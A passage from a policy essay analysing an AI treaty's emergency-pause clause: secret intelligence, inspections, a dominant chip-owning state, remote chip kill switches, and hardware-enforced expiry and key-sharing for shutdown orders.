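By contrast, the clause is deliberately slow to permit new training. If an attack were under way and only a newly trained model could stop it, waiting for the council and the panel might be disastrous. Such a case seems less likely than a government falsely claiming to face one, but someone who expects AI attacks to develop within hours could reasonably disagree.

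Secret evidence is harder to handle, because governments often learn about a violation from spies and don't want to reveal them. Under this clause, a government could tell the inspectors where to look without telling them how it knew. The inspectors would have to find evidence themselves before anyone could order a pause. The draft treaties require a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection.

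That works at declared sites, but a secret one has no monitors, and the state that hosts it may deny that it exists. The clause does not solve this problem, so other governments would be left with sanctions, sabotage or force, which is why Scher and colleagues included protective actions. A settlement could still require a state to show its evidence to a few neutral experts before attacking, unless waiting would make the attack impossible.

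### A dominant state

Suppose one country owns most of the world's advanced chips. A pause that covers every similar site would hurt it the most, so it would have a reason not to raise false alarms about a rival. It could still try to word the list of triggering events so that the list never applied to its own sites. The parties should therefore, as far as possible, agree on the list before anyone knows whose project it will affect.

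No wording can stop the dominant state from ignoring a pause, as the American response to WTO rulings shows. The clause would make defection easier to see, because the government would be training after a known date without the required votes. Other states would still have to decide whether to act. The United States and China might also refuse to sign a treaty that takes away their vote when one of their own sites causes the alarm. If so, a longer first pause without a vote would be a weaker substitute.

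Scher and colleagues mention a technical answer that they leave out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. This would make withdrawal much less attractive, but it would give each government an emergency power with no trigger, no vote and no expiry, and a frightened leader might use it first. A switch that stopped the chips for a few days and then released them would keep some of the deterrence and do less damage in a false alarm.

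### Enforcement by machines

South Korea's martial law failed partly because soldiers held back. If software carried out a pause by cutting power to chips, an unlawful order with valid passwords would take effect at every site at once, with nobody there to hesitate. AI systems that guarded buildings or blocked communications would replace more of the people whose reluctance has sometimes saved a constitution.

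One advantage of automation is that engineers can build the expiry date into the hardware that enforces a shutdown, whereas an officer may go on obeying after an emergency power has expired, out of habit or fear. Halted chips could resume work after seven days unless the hardware received a renewal signed by enough council members. The same hardware could block any order that lacked the required signatures.

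Drafters would have to choose carefully what happens by default when governments do not act. Scher and colleagues also mention chips that stop working unless several governments keep approving their licences. That would make it hard to leave the treaty, but any one of those governments could disable a rival's chips by not renewing its approval, without declaring an emergency or giving a reason. The safer default is for chips to keep running within their ordinary limits when an emergency measure would tighten those limits, and for the extra computing to stay locked when a measure would loosen them.

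Software cannot replace a soldier's judgment that an order is clearly illegal. A partial substitute, again an inference, is to let machines carry out only the reversible steps and require people for the rest. For example, deleting a model or dismantling a cluster could require staff from at least two countries to be physically present, each with a legal right to refuse. They would also need protection from punishment at home, because fear of it could deter them from refusing.

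Somebody must also be able to repair and update the locks, but anyone who could do so alone could change the expiry date, remove the signature check and issue orders that every site would obey. The update keys therefore need to be divided among states in the same way as the emergency power itself.
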